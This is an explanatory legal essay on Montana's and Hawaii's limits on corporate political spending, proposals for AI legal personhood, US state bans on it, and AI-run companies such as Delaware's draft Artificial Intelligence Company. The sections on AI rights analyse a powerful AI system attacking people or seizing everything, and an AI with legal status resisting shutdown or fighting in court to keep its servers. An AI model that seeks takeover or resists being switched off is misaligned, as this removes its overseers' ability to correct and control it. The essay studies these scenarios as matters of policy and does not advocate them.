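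In Montana the plan went to the voters. Moore told Bloomberg Government that the state suited him because supporters there didn't have to win over unions, business groups or party leaders (*Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*). Business groups sued to keep the measure off the ballot, but the state's supreme court unanimously let it proceed and left its constitutionality for later (Montana Public Radio, *State Supreme Court dismisses challenge to 'dark money' initiative*, 2026). *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026) reports that voters approved Initiative 194 on 3 November by 65% to 34%, with 97% of the vote counted.

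The full text appears in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*. If Nora and Piet had incorporated their bakery in Montana and it paid $5,000 for radio advertisements against a local flour tax, the payment would be void under the initiative and the company would forfeit its limited liability. If the bakery then failed with $180,000 in unpaid bills, its creditors could try to take the owners' houses. To regain its privileges, the company would have to give up an amount equal to the $5,000 and certify that it would obey the law in future. Nora could still buy the same advertisements with her own money.

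If the bakery were a Delaware corporation with a shop in Montana, the payment would still be void and the attorney general could still sue. But the forfeiture covers only privileges that Montana confers, so the owners would keep their limited liability under Delaware law. The harshest penalty therefore falls on local firms, although much of the anger behind the initiative was about money from outside the state.

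The law also doesn't limit political giving by rich individuals. Moore accepts that it won't stop Elon Musk from writing a large check, but he says it would stop donors from hiding behind a nonprofit that passes their money to a PAC, because nonprofits could no longer give to PACs.

### Can a state withhold a right by withholding a power?

History supports Moore's argument. Free Speech For People's *FSFP statement in support of the Montana Plan* notes that states once gave corporations only limited powers for narrow purposes, and that nobody thought a canal company had a constitutional right to run a bank. Moore told Reason, a libertarian magazine, that every corporate right "attaches to some kind of power" granted by a state, and that *Citizens United* rested on the false assumption that states would never change those powers. The case also concerned a federal law, and Congress had not created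 Citizens United, the corporation that brought it.

Bradley Smith's reply, that a state can't make companies surrender constitutional protections in exchange for incorporation, relies on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped California from denying a property tax break to veterans who wouldn't sign a loyalty oath. California didn't have to offer the tax break, but withholding it from people because of their speech was in effect a fine on that speech. A company denied limited liability because it wouldn't surrender its constitutional protections would seem to face a much bigger fine.

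Moore's best precedent is probably a 1983 case in which the Court let Congress deny tax-deductible donations to a group that lobbied. The Court reasoned that Congress had only declined to subsidize the lobbying. Montana could argue that it is likewise declining to provide the corporate form for politics, and that owners can still speak for themselves. But three justices stressed in 1983 that the group could lobby through a separate affiliate, and Kennedy rejected a similar alternative, the PAC, in *Citizens United*. He also wrote that a state can't demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in exchange for the legal advantages it gives companies.

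Alabama had tried something similar against the NAACP. The state demanded its membership lists and sued to expel it for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the expulsion in 1964. Justice John Marshall Harlan II wrote that the case was about people's freedom to associate, not "the privilege of a corporation to do business in a State". The cases differ because Alabama singled out one group for its views, while Montana treats all groups alike. But Moore's theory has no obvious limit. If a state can withhold the power to spend on elections, it could presumably also withhold the power to publish editorials, and a later legislature could repeal the exemption for news.

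The theory is even weaker for companies from other states, since Montana didn't create them. States can set terms for admitting such companies, as Pennsylvania did in *Pembina*, but since the early twentieth century the Court has refused to let states require companies to give up constitutional rights.

### The lawsuits

The Grassroot Institute, a Hawaii think tank, sued over Act 11 on 5 June 2026. Its lawyer, Owen Yeates, told Reason that individuals use corporations to exercise their own rights, which is the aggregate theory. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced a second suit (*U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights*, 2026). Its lawyer emphasized the speaker's identity more, arguing that officials can't decide "who gets to participate in public debate".

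The law's opponents include the national ACLU, a civil liberties group, as well as businesses. In *The ACLU Didn't Need To Join This Fight*, Silvert (2026) gave up his ACLU membership in protest. The watchdog group CREW supports the law and told the court that the safeguards Kennedy counted on have failed (*The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*). It says that groups hid the sources of almost $2 billion in the 2024 elections. This is a good argument that Kennedy was too optimistic about disclosure, but it supports better disclosure rules at least as well as a ban, and the Court has already upheld such rules.

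Judge Leslie Kobayashi has both Hawaii cases. She heard the Grassroot Institute's request to suspend the law on 13 October, and decided in November to rule on the Chamber's request without a hearing. She had not ruled on either request by 13 November, according to Wing. That day the court refused a brief from the law's sponsor and other supporters. Hawaii will also soon have a new attorney general. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators on 29 November to ask the nominee where he stands on the law.

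Opponents of Montana's Initiative 194 filed suit 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include several nonprofits and the state Republican Party, which isn't a corporation but benefits from corporate spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). Montana had banned corporate election spending in 1912, after mining magnates bribed legislators, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2012 because it conflicted with *Citizens United*, which gives the plaintiffs a strong precedent. Initiative 194 is worded differently but would stop many of the same payments, so the lower courts will probably block it unless the Supreme Court wants to reconsider the precedent.

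Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, had found the initiative legally sufficient for the ballot, but he thinks it infringes free speech and won't defend it (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). The group that sponsored it has asked to defend it instead (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Unless a court intervenes, the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, and Knudsen will be responsible for enforcing it.

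## Proposals to make AI systems legal persons since 1992

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether a computer program could be a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, he imagined programs taking over a trust's investments and payments until the human trustee only signed documents. A program that invested badly would have no money to pay damages, but Solum thought insurance could cover them. He then considered an AI system that demanded constitutional rights, for example by invoking the ban on slavery against its owner. He thought such a system might have a good case if it behaved like a person and worked enough like a human mind, but he saw no need to decide yet.

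An AI trustee would need the ordinary powers of a company, while an AI system resisting its owner would need the protections of a human being. Early proposals to lawmakers mostly concerned these company powers and who should pay when a machine does harm. In *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, Scherer (2016) compared AI developers to business owners before limited liability. The maker of a defective product usually has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. A system that keeps learning after its sale may do things nobody could have predicted, so its maker has a reason to limit how much it can learn. Scherer suggested that treating the system as a separate legal person, with limited liability for its makers, might solve this. But lawmakers can cap liability without creating a new legal person, as Congress did for nuclear power plants in 1957.

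### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution, by 396 votes to 123, asking the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that the resolution was about liability and did not propose rights for robots.

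In April 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics published an open letter against the European Parliament's suggestion that robots could be legal persons. They argued that robots fitted no existing model of legal personhood, because a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, and companies and trusts depend on human beings to direct them. That argument isn't conclusive, because a legislature can create a status that fits no existing model, as New Zealand's did for a river. Their objection that Parliament was overestimating what robots could do was stronger.

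The European Parliament changed its position in an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI. It found no need to give AI systems legal personality and said liability should fall on the people and firms that build and run them. In 2024 the European Union extended its rules on defective products to software.

### The argument from corporations

The case for AI legal personality on the corporate model has four steps:

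1. Legislatures give companies legal personality because it is useful.
2. Companies aren't conscious, so a legal person doesn't have to be.
3. It would be useful if some AI systems could own property, make contracts and answer for harm in their own names.
4. Legislatures should therefore make those systems legal persons.

The first step fits most of the history, and the second is true. Chesterman separates instrumental reasons for legal personality, which concern its usefulness, from inherent reasons, which concern the moral worth of the recipient. Consciousness matters only to the inherent reasons. He accepts that most countries could make AI systems legal persons, but he thinks none has to and none should.

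The dispute is therefore about the third step, which the success of companies does little to support. A company's separate assets are useful because they let a flour merchant lend to a bakery without investigating its 10,000 shareholders, but an AI system has no shareholders. It also doesn't need legal personality to make contracts, since Chesterman notes that American law already treats a deal concluded by a program as binding on whoever uses the program.

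Supporters' strongest example is harm that is nobody's fault. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a commentary in AI Frontiers (2026), describes a hypothetical autonomous AI agent that injures someone when no particular person or firm was negligent. If the victim has to prove negligence, she gets nothing. Making the agent a legal person would give her someone to sue, but so would a rule that its operator must pay regardless of fault, and the operator is more likely to have money.

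### Who pays and who can be punished

Suppose a self-driving Harbor Bread van hits a cyclist, and a court awards her $3 million. If the driving system is a legal person and is solely liable, she can collect only from its assets and insurance. She gets nothing if it has neither, and $200,000 if that is all the bakery has given it. Insurance could cover the full $3 million, but the policy would pay her the same amount if the bakery held it.

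Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personality for AI systems in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They agreed that the law could recognize AI systems as persons, but warned that people would use these legal persons to escape liability and that victims would have no good way to enforce their rights. They cited the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the House of Lords held that its creditors couldn't collect from the governments because it was a separate legal person.

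Supporters reply that courts could pierce the veil and make an AI system's developer pay. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, doubts that this would protect victims, since courts rarely pierce the veil of companies. She adds that a developer nearly always has more money than it has set aside for its AI system, so victims do better by suing the developer.

An AI person with too few assets to cover the cyclist's claim would be no worse for the cyclist than Harbor Vans, the subsidiary with $200,000. Company law has not solved the problem of legal persons that can't pay for the harm they cause, though critics sometimes write as if it had. That is a poor reason to create a second kind of legal person with the same defect.

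Punishment is harder to compare. The people a company acts through can go to prison, but in practice the law often relies on fines. The Boeing case, for example, ended without a conviction. AI Frontiers suggests that fines might work on an AI agent too, even if it feels nothing. An agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026) answers that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI system, or threatening to switch it off, would deter it as a fine or prison deters a person. Brakel is right, but researchers could test this before any legislature had to rely on it.

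### Rights as a reason to cooperate

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the more ambitious argument that letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue could protect people from systems whose goals conflict with ours. They use game theory to make this argument. Suppose people and a powerful AI system can each leave the other alone or attack, where an attack by people means shutting the system down permanently. The payoffs here are invented, and the people's payoff is listed first.

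| | The system leaves people alone | The system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the system alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get from peace. If the system could keep what it earns and enforce its contracts, trade might raise the value of peace to 7 for each side. Neither would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner, which yields only 5. Rights against cruelty wouldn't have this effect, because they give people nothing in return.

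The result depends on the payoffs. If a very capable system could get 20 by seizing everything, an income of 7 wouldn't stop it. The wealth it earned in peacetime might also make an attack easier, which is why AI Frontiers lists the accumulation of money and power among the risks of AI personality. Even when peace is worth 7, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The system would therefore have to trust people to keep respecting its rights, which would be hard because a legislature can repeal them.

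### Copies, mergers and new versions

A lender to Harbor Bread knows who her debtor is, because the company has one entry in a public register. An AI system can be harder to identify. Suppose a system called Pilot borrows $1 million and someone makes 999 copies of it. If every copy owes the debt, copies that received none of the money will be insolvent from the start. If only the original owes it, Pilot can transfer its money to a copy and leave the lender with a debtor that has no assets. A developer might also merge Pilot with another system or retrain it until it behaves quite differently, and it isn't obvious whether the debt should survive.

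Companies also divide and merge, and a company can use a division called the Texas two-step to leave creditors with claims against the half that has few assets. Registration makes each company traceable and courts can reverse unfair transfers, though these measures don't always work well. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by giving legal personhood to a registered fund, whatever software controlled it. This would probably work, but the fund would then be the legal person and Pilot would be its manager, much as in an ordinary company.

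Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid some of these difficulties in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate from one another. An AI agent could be answerable for its contracts, for example, without anyone deciding whether it is conscious or should vote. This resembles Kurki's account of personhood as a cluster of features. Their proposal is the most practical because each duty is chosen to solve a particular problem. But it could leave a lot of legal complexity to sort out later if every type of agent had its own bundle and exceptions.

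Copying AI systems does the most damage where a legal outcome depends on the number of persons, as in voting. Brakel fears that a company could make a million near-identical voters overnight. But the law could let AI systems own property without letting them vote, and companies, which can own property, have no constitutional right to vote.

A more realistic worry is that AI systems would gain free speech rights. The US Supreme Court has protected corporate political speech since *Bellotti*, so Brakel's description of corporate personality as a "thin" status that stops well short of free speech isn't true in the United States. Companies began with powers to own, contract and sue, and later won constitutional rights through the courts. An AI system given the same modest powers might do the same. An AI system with nobody behind it has a weak claim if judges decide that corporate rights derive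 from the people behind the company, but a stronger one if they protect speech for its value to listeners, as the Court reasoned in *Bellotti*.

The company behind the chatbot service Character.AI has already tried the argument about listeners. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after using the service sued the company in 2024. Ehrett quotes its lawyers' reply that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". The company is already a legal person, so its lawyers didn't need to argue that the chatbot was one. In 2025 the trial judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

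### Switching off a legal person

An AI system with the status of a company would be much easier to shut down than one with the status of a human being. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law creates fictional persons such as companies but only recognizes natural persons. A legislature that creates a company can limit its rights or dissolve it, but it can't abolish a human being's right to life by repealing a statute.

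Alexander and colleagues compare classifying future AI systems as objects, as fictional persons, or as non-fictional persons with rights like those of human beings. They think treating current systems as objects is adequate, but they expect trouble once people want to marry humanlike robots, leave them money or set them free, since the law allows none of this with an object. They tentatively conclude that non-fictional personhood might keep the law most coherent for some advanced systems, and that hybrid classifications would make it less coherent.

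Coherence seems a weak reason for a step as large as giving AI systems natural-type rights. American law has long treated a company as a separate person for one purpose and as its shareholders for another, without preventing commerce. A legislature could also refuse to let people marry robots, and the law would still be easy enough to understand. Evidence that an AI system can suffer would be a better reason for natural-type rights, but that is a different argument from the one about companies.

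Ehrett sees a second route to such rights, through animals. In the last decade the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, arguing that they were self-aware and could plan. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Ehrett wants courts to treat AI systems as tools under ordinary product law, and to fall back on the animal cases when a system acts more independently. That fallback looks risky for an opponent of AI personhood, because an AI agent that can read and perform a contract may be better at bearing duties than a chimpanzee, and the court's reasoning could then support giving it rights. Ehrett also fears that legal personhood for AI would weaken family life and harden attitudes toward disabled people. Those effects would depend at least as much on how people use chatbots as on whether chatbots are legal persons.

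Several prominent people in AI, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, object that rights for AI systems would make dangerous ones harder to stop. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that this concern applies only to natural-type status, because a state can already dissolve a corporate person.

Dissolving a company ends its legal existence but doesn't stop the machines it owns. If Delaware dissolved a bakery company, someone would still have to turn off the ovens. Similarly, ending an AI system's legal personhood would not shut the system down. American companies also have a constitutional right not to lose property without due process, so an AI system with corporate status might go to court to keep its servers. After *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), states began to reserve the power to change corporate charters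 when they granted them, and a legislature that created AI persons would be wise to do the same.

For natural-type persons, Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends a system while preserving its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, so it can resume later. A kill-switch destroys the system. They compare suspension to quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary commitment to a hospital, all of which the law allows for public safety despite a strong right to liberty. They conclude that American law could require an off-switch even for AI systems with a right to continued existence, subject to periodic review, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They don't propose such rights for current systems or recommend building systems that would deserve them.

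The comparison with quarantine is persuasive in the ordinary case, where officials suspect a fault and have time to investigate. It is less persuasive if the system can copy itself, because a patient can only be in one place. Officials would have to suspend every copy, perhaps before any hearing. A suspension that nobody intends to lift would also begin to resemble a kill-switch. If the system had corporate-type status, it would have no right to continued existence for a court to weigh.

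### State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI, declare that it isn't conscious, or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Four states have banned AI personhood.

| State | Enacted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" |
| North Dakota | April 2023 | The state code's definition of "person" leaves out AI |
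| Utah | 2024 | No government body may grant or recognize legal personhood for AI |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | "Person" in the state code "does not include artificial intelligence", software, hardware "or any type of machine" |

The early bans on AI personhood were mostly about nature. Campaigners had been seeking rights for rivers, and ChatGPT did not yet exist when Idaho passed its statute. That statute also covers animals and "environmental elements" (*Idaho Legislation*), and Utah's list includes weather and astronomical objects. The Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms".

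Later bills concentrate on AI. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood" and declare that they have no consciousness or self-awareness. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) found little prospect of the state acting before its December deadline. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar them from marrying. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

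Tennessee's bill began in the same style. As first written, it would also have defined "life" and "natural person", but the Senate reduced it to a change in one definition (LegiList has both versions). The shorter version is better law. Legal personality doesn't depend on consciousness, as the history of companies shows, so a legislature can refuse it to AI systems without taking a position on what they experience. A declaration that AI isn't conscious adds nothing to the ban and may turn out to be false.

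The Regulatory Review objects that the bans contain no expiry date and no procedure for reconsidering them as the science changes. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute at any time, so this matters less than it may seem. The bans mainly stop judges from recognizing AI personhood case by case. American companies acquired constitutional rights through a court ruling, *Santa Clara*, which gives some reason to leave the decision to legislatures. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it takes too much power from the courts, and the case was pending in June 2026.

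Kentucky may be the next state to rule out legal personhood for AI. In September 2026 Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that people who use it to commit a crime remain criminally liable (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*; Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). The Kentucky General Assembly can't act on any bill until its session opens on 5 January 2027.

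The provision on criminal liability would probably have more effect than the one on personhood. AI systems have no legal personality in Kentucky now, so denying it changes little, and a ban on personhood wouldn't determine whom a victim can sue. A recent California law deals with that problem more directly. Kalantry explains that it prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

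The bans also don't affect companies' legal status. Idaho's statute preserves the status of existing corporations, and the original Tennessee bill kept "corporation, firm, company, or association" in its definition of "person" (LegiPlex). In Idaho, a company can own a bank account but an AI system can't. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't address whether an AI system could run a company.

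## Companies run by AI since 2014: control, liability and tax

An AI system can use the powers of a legal person without being one, by running a company. The company, which is already a legal person, owns the money and makes the contracts, and the software decides what the company does.

An ordinary Delaware corporation is poorly suited to being run by AI, because every director has to be a natural person. A limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need directors. Its owners, called members, run it under a contract called an operating agreement, which can contain almost anything, including a promise that the company will do whatever a program decides.

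### A company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how to remove the human owners altogether. His method has three steps:

1. Nora forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular program directs.
3. She withdraws without naming a successor.

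If the company survives her departure, it is a legal person that nobody owns, and the program controls its bank account.

The last step is doubtful. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, because the act doesn't list it among the rules that founders can't change. But an operating agreement is an agreement among members, and Nora's company has no members left to be bound by it or to amend it. A court might also doubt that legislators allowed flexible agreements so that companies could exist without owners. Bayern's fallback was to have two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member although no human owns either. That arrangement is harder to reject on the wording of the statute, though a judge could still call it a sham.

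A program can run a company even if the founder stays on as a member, as long as the founder never interferes, so the dispute over the founder leaving matters less. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that a 2023 article in *Science* argued that the law of several states doesn't clearly stop an AI system from running a company. The legal scholar Reyes notes that Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 expressly allowed LLCs managed by software. Most of these firms use simple programs that carry out fixed instructions, not AI agents. For a company with no human control, Reyes suggests a "limited personhood" that would let it be sued and buy insurance but give it no other rights.

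Lynn LoPucki took Bayern's idea as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled solely by software would do best in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest. Incorporation would let the software trade under a company name without revealing that no human was behind it. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A state that banned such companies would achieve little, because they could move to another state, and states compete for registration fees.

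Part of this danger is old, since criminals already hide behind companies with nominal owners. But police who trace the ownership of an ordinary shell company can hope to find somebody to charge. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, thinks newer laws requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly met LoPucki's concerns. That is too optimistic about the United States, where the Treasury exempted domestic companies from its disclosure rule in March 2025.

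### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

In July 2025 Delaware's governor signed a resolution telling the state's AI commission to design a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). A sandbox is a supervised trial in which firms get temporary relief from some rules. The Secretary of State had formed a group to which the idea was relevant, and by December a subcommittee was turning that group's ideas into possible legislation, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and would create a new kind of firm, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

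Suppose Harbor Bread wants an AI agent to run its flour buying. Harbor Bread applies to a committee with ten voting members, including Delaware's Secretary of State, Attorney General and Chief Justice. It has to describe the risks to its trading partners and to strangers, list the laws it wants relief from, swear that it can switch the agent off, and prove that both it and the company it would form have enough money. The committee normally decides within 30 days, and nobody can appeal. If the committee agrees, Harbor Bread forms Harbor Flour AIC and has 24 months to finish the test.

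Harbor Bread is then the company's only member, and the draft divides the powers between it and the agent.

| | The AI agent | Harbor Bread |
|---|---|---|
| Run the business and make its contracts | Yes | Only while there is no agent |
| Pay out profits to the member | Yes | Yes |
| Sue in the company's name | No | Yes |
| Change the company's stated purpose | No | Yes |
| Retrain the agent | No | Yes |
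| Close the company | No | Yes |

The draft doesn't require a human to manage an AIC. During the trial the member can't be a human either, because it must be a Delaware organization. The only people involved are therefore those behind Harbor Bread and a named representative who receives legal papers. But the draft rules out Bayern's company, because an AIC with no member dissolves and one AIC can't be the member of another.

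Under the draft, the agent is a "person" only in its role as manager and owns nothing. The company holds the property and owes the debts. The company is presumed to know any fact that its agent has stored or can derive from its training, and the agent is presumed to have intended whatever a prudent human would have foreseen. The presumption about knowledge settles in advance whose knowledge counts as the company's, the question Lord Hoffmann faced in *Meridian*. It may be too broad, since an agent trained on much of the internet would be presumed to know a vast amount.

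Before dealing with a miller, Harbor Flour must disclose who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, that Delaware doesn't endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an organization, so on this wording the miller must be a firm and Harbor Flour couldn't sell bread to consumers. This restriction doesn't protect someone hit by one of the company's trucks, who would have received no disclosure.

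### What the owner could lose

The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital. An AIC would have to hold at least that much cash, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than the same amount. It could buy insurance but wouldn't have to.

Suppose the minimum capital is $50,000, Harbor Flour has $60,000, and its agent makes a mistake that costs a milling company $500,000. The draft starts from ordinary limited liability, so the miller can collect $60,000 from Harbor Flour and nothing from Harbor Bread. If Harbor Flour had enough capital when the mistake happened, the miller can't argue that it was merely Harbor Bread's tool, a common ground for veil piercing. Harbor Bread would have to pay if it had used Harbor Flour for fraud or a willful violation of law, or had let it trade outside its stated purpose.

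Another provision seems to remove much of this protection. It requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. With a new debt of $500,000, Harbor Flour needs more than $550,000 in assets. Read literally, the draft would make Harbor Bread put in at least $490,000, and the miller could then collect in full.

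But the draft also says that a member isn't liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", which is hard to reconcile with the duty to add money. If the duty prevails, Harbor Bread risks more than the owner of an ordinary LLC. If the limit on liability prevails, what the miller gets depends mostly on the minimum the Secretary of State has chosen. Legislators would need to settle this before passing the bill.

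### The case for the trial and the objections

The Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, made the state's case with John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai and co-wrote the *Science* article. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), they argue that AI agents can already do business by themselves and that a ban wouldn't stop them. Unless the United States offers an accountable legal form, they say, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Victims can sue a registered company, and officials can shut it down.

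This is only partly convincing. An operator who wants to stay anonymous won't apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General, and an honest operator doesn't need a new form of company. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the staff since April 2026. An AIC would mainly add legal recognition of the agent as manager and a clearer liability shield for the owner.

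The better argument for the program is that a small trial would give legislators evidence before they decide anything permanent. Supporters told Spotlight Delaware that the state could learn how businesses run by AI operate. The program would end after 30 months, the agent would have to record everything it did, and officials could suspend a test at once. The legislature would also reserve the power to change or repeal the law for existing AICs.

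It is less clear how much the public would learn. Patrick Callahan, a member of the AI commission, promised a trial with regulators and the public "involved from the start", according to Government Technology. Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many of the records from the state's freedom of information law, but the committee would have to publish a final report.

Stan notes a conflict of interest, since the official who would run the program and the head of the firm building it co-wrote the public case for it. The Chief Justice's seat on the committee is also awkward, because disputes over an AIC's contracts would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, and appeals from that court go to his.

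On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer to ask for documents about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), Comer thinks the new company form would help owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by their AI systems, and would protect powerful AI companies and their investors. He also fears that hidden interests are using state AI projects to win rules that favor them over competitors.

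Whether Comer is right about liability depends on how a court would read the duty to add money. His complaint is strongest for injured strangers, who never chose to deal with an AIC. The letter is a request for evidence of favoritism, but confidential records and decisions that nobody can appeal would make it hard to detect.

The proposal was still a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn, and no legislator had introduced it. It would need the support of three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax. The drafters wrote it for a legislature whose term has since ended, so a sponsor would have to introduce it in the new one, which meets in January 2027.

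### A human holding company in Europe

Karsten Brensing, who runs the AGI Rights Project, proposes a similar structure for different reasons. He wants people and advanced AI systems to cooperate under institutions that don't depend on knowing whether the systems are conscious. In his plan, each AI system works through an operating company that has a fixed purpose and belongs to a holding company controlled by people. Those people can limit or close the operating company. A pilot with limited companies in the European Union is "currently under development".

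The structure's main attraction is that it needs no new statute, and its weakness is liability. Brensing lists "ultimate human liability" among the safeguards and places it in the holding company. As a shareholder, though, the holding company wouldn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so it would have to guarantee them and have enough money to honor the guarantee. Otherwise the cyclist Harbor Vans injured would be no better off under Brensing's plan.

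### A hundred companies with the same defect

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, has modeled how limited liability would affect AI companies. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) sets out his argument. Such companies would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business into many, each with very little money.

Suppose an owner runs 100 AI agents through one company with $1,000,000. One agent causes a loss of $500,000, and the company pays in full. If the owner had put each agent in its own company with $10,000, the victim would get $10,000, or 2% of her loss. A minimum capital requirement doesn't help much if the minimum is small. Banning single-agent companies doesn't help much either, because a company with five agents would have $50,000 and could pay only 10% of the loss.

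Ordinary firms can split themselves up too, as the taxi owner in Walkovszky v. Carlton did. But all 100 AI agents may run on the same model, so a defect in it can make them all fail on the same day. The victims would then have $50 million in losses and the companies only $1 million between them, so each victim would recover 2%, the same as if a single company had held all the assets and run all the agents.

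The table adds invented probabilities. Each agent has a 1% chance a year of causing a $500,000 loss, and the owner restores the capital every year. Losses average $500,000 a year in every case, and the table shows the share that victims recover on average.

| | Agents fail independently | All 100 fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One company with $1,000,000 | 90% | 2% |
| 100 companies with $10,000 each | 2% | 2% |

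Making the owner liable for all 100 companies together would raise the recovery from 2% to 90% when failures are independent, but it would not help with a defect that the companies share. The model's developer is the firm that can prevent such a defect, and Zucca finds that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

Zucca compares this with mortgage lending. A lender that bundles and sells its loans has less reason to check the borrowers, so regulators make it keep at least 5% of the risk. An AI developer passes on risk in a similar way, but to victims who can't charge for accepting it. He calculates that the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model can't pay.

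Insurance-style capital rules also have a gap. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose the shared defect has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking each year. That is too rare for the rule to cover, so the companies would need no capital for it. A safety test that halved the chance would prevent an average of $25,000 in losses a year. But the companies' owner never has more than $1 million at stake, so the test would save the owner only $500 a year, and the owner wouldn't pay $1,000 for it.

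Zucca therefore proposes three changes. Courts should add together the liability of companies under common control. Developers should pay for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to cover it. Regulators should judge capital rules by whether they reward prevention as well as whether firms stay solvent.

The reasoning is sound, but the size of the problem depends on how often shared defects cause serious harm, which nobody yet knows. Making developers liable would be hardest where anyone can download a model, because the developer may not know who is using it or for what. Delaware's trial avoids the splitting problem for now because every test needs its own application. It would arise if the state later let anyone create an AIC by filling in a form.

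### Taxing the machine

The Delaware draft treats an AIC as a partnership for state tax, so its profit is taxed as the member's income. This pass-through taxation works because the draft requires an AIC to have a member. The company itself would pay $1,000 a year, and if it failed, the state would collect that before any other creditor was paid.

In a 2017 article and a later book, *Taxing Robots*, the Swiss tax scholar Xavier Oberson proposed first taxing firms that use robots, based on the salary a human would have earned for the same work. Later, if robots could hold money of their own, the law might give them a tax capacity, meaning that a robot would owe tax in its own name, as companies came to do.

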